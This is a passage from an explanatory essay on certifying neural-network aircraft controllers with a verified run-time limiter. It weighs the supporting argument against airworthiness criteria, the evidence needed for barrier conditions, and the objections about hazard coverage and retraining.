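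The handbook assumes that engineers verify the controller and the vehicle, and conclude from this that the aircraft is safe. Rowanhill and colleagues replace this with a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle, plus the properties of the limiter. They found two criteria for which the usual methods fell short:

- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. Nobody can verify the network over its whole range of inputs, so they verify that the network and limiter together respect the safety constraints. They see no limitation in this approach.
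- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument covers only hazards that the limiter's constraints prevent, so it satisfies the criterion only in part.

For both, they wrote a structured argument that breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. To show that a barrier condition is right, for example, the applicant would need expert review of the safety constraint, tests of the aircraft model against better simulations, limits on disturbances such as wind, and records of every delay. Engineers also have to show that the limiter can satisfy all the conditions at once.

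A WP proof would support one part of this argument, the claim that the code implements the limiter correctly. Most of the evidence about the barrier conditions concerns the physical model. The safety claim also holds only if the aircraft carries out the commands correctly and stays under the system's uninterrupted control. Rowanhill and colleagues analysed an abstract design, so an applicant could use their work as an example of how to argue for approval, but not as evidence that an authority has accepted the argument. Military criteria don't bind the FAA or EASA.

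### A route to certification, or partial mitigation

Supporters of run-time assurance have a strong practical argument. Rowanhill and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional verification of a neural controller would take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A monitor lets engineers concentrate on a small amount of code that they can prove. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include staff from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, argue that this approach could allow functions that authorities would otherwise never accept. They also cite earlier work that gives partial credit for whatever evidence exists about the network instead of treating it as a complete black box.

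Sceptics can still object that a monitor only protects against hazards that somebody has turned into a constraint. Criterion 14.3.3 has this gap. F3269's coverage rule also forbids the network to operate wherever no recovery is possible, which may include the part of the flight where it would be most useful. And if the recovery function must be able to fly anywhere the network can, the applicant still has to build a conventional controller at the highest level.

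The two sides differ most over what happens when the network changes. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification as a benefit, and retraining does leave the monitor's proof valid. But Littlewood and Rushby's bound depends on the network's failure rate, and the rate of needless trips depends on how close to the limits the network flies the aircraft. Retraining could change both rates, so somebody would have to measure them again before the new network flew.

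The supporters have the better argument when the aircraft is taxiing, because the hazards are few and a needless stop usually causes only a delay. The sceptics' objections are stronger in flight, especially during a camera-based landing.
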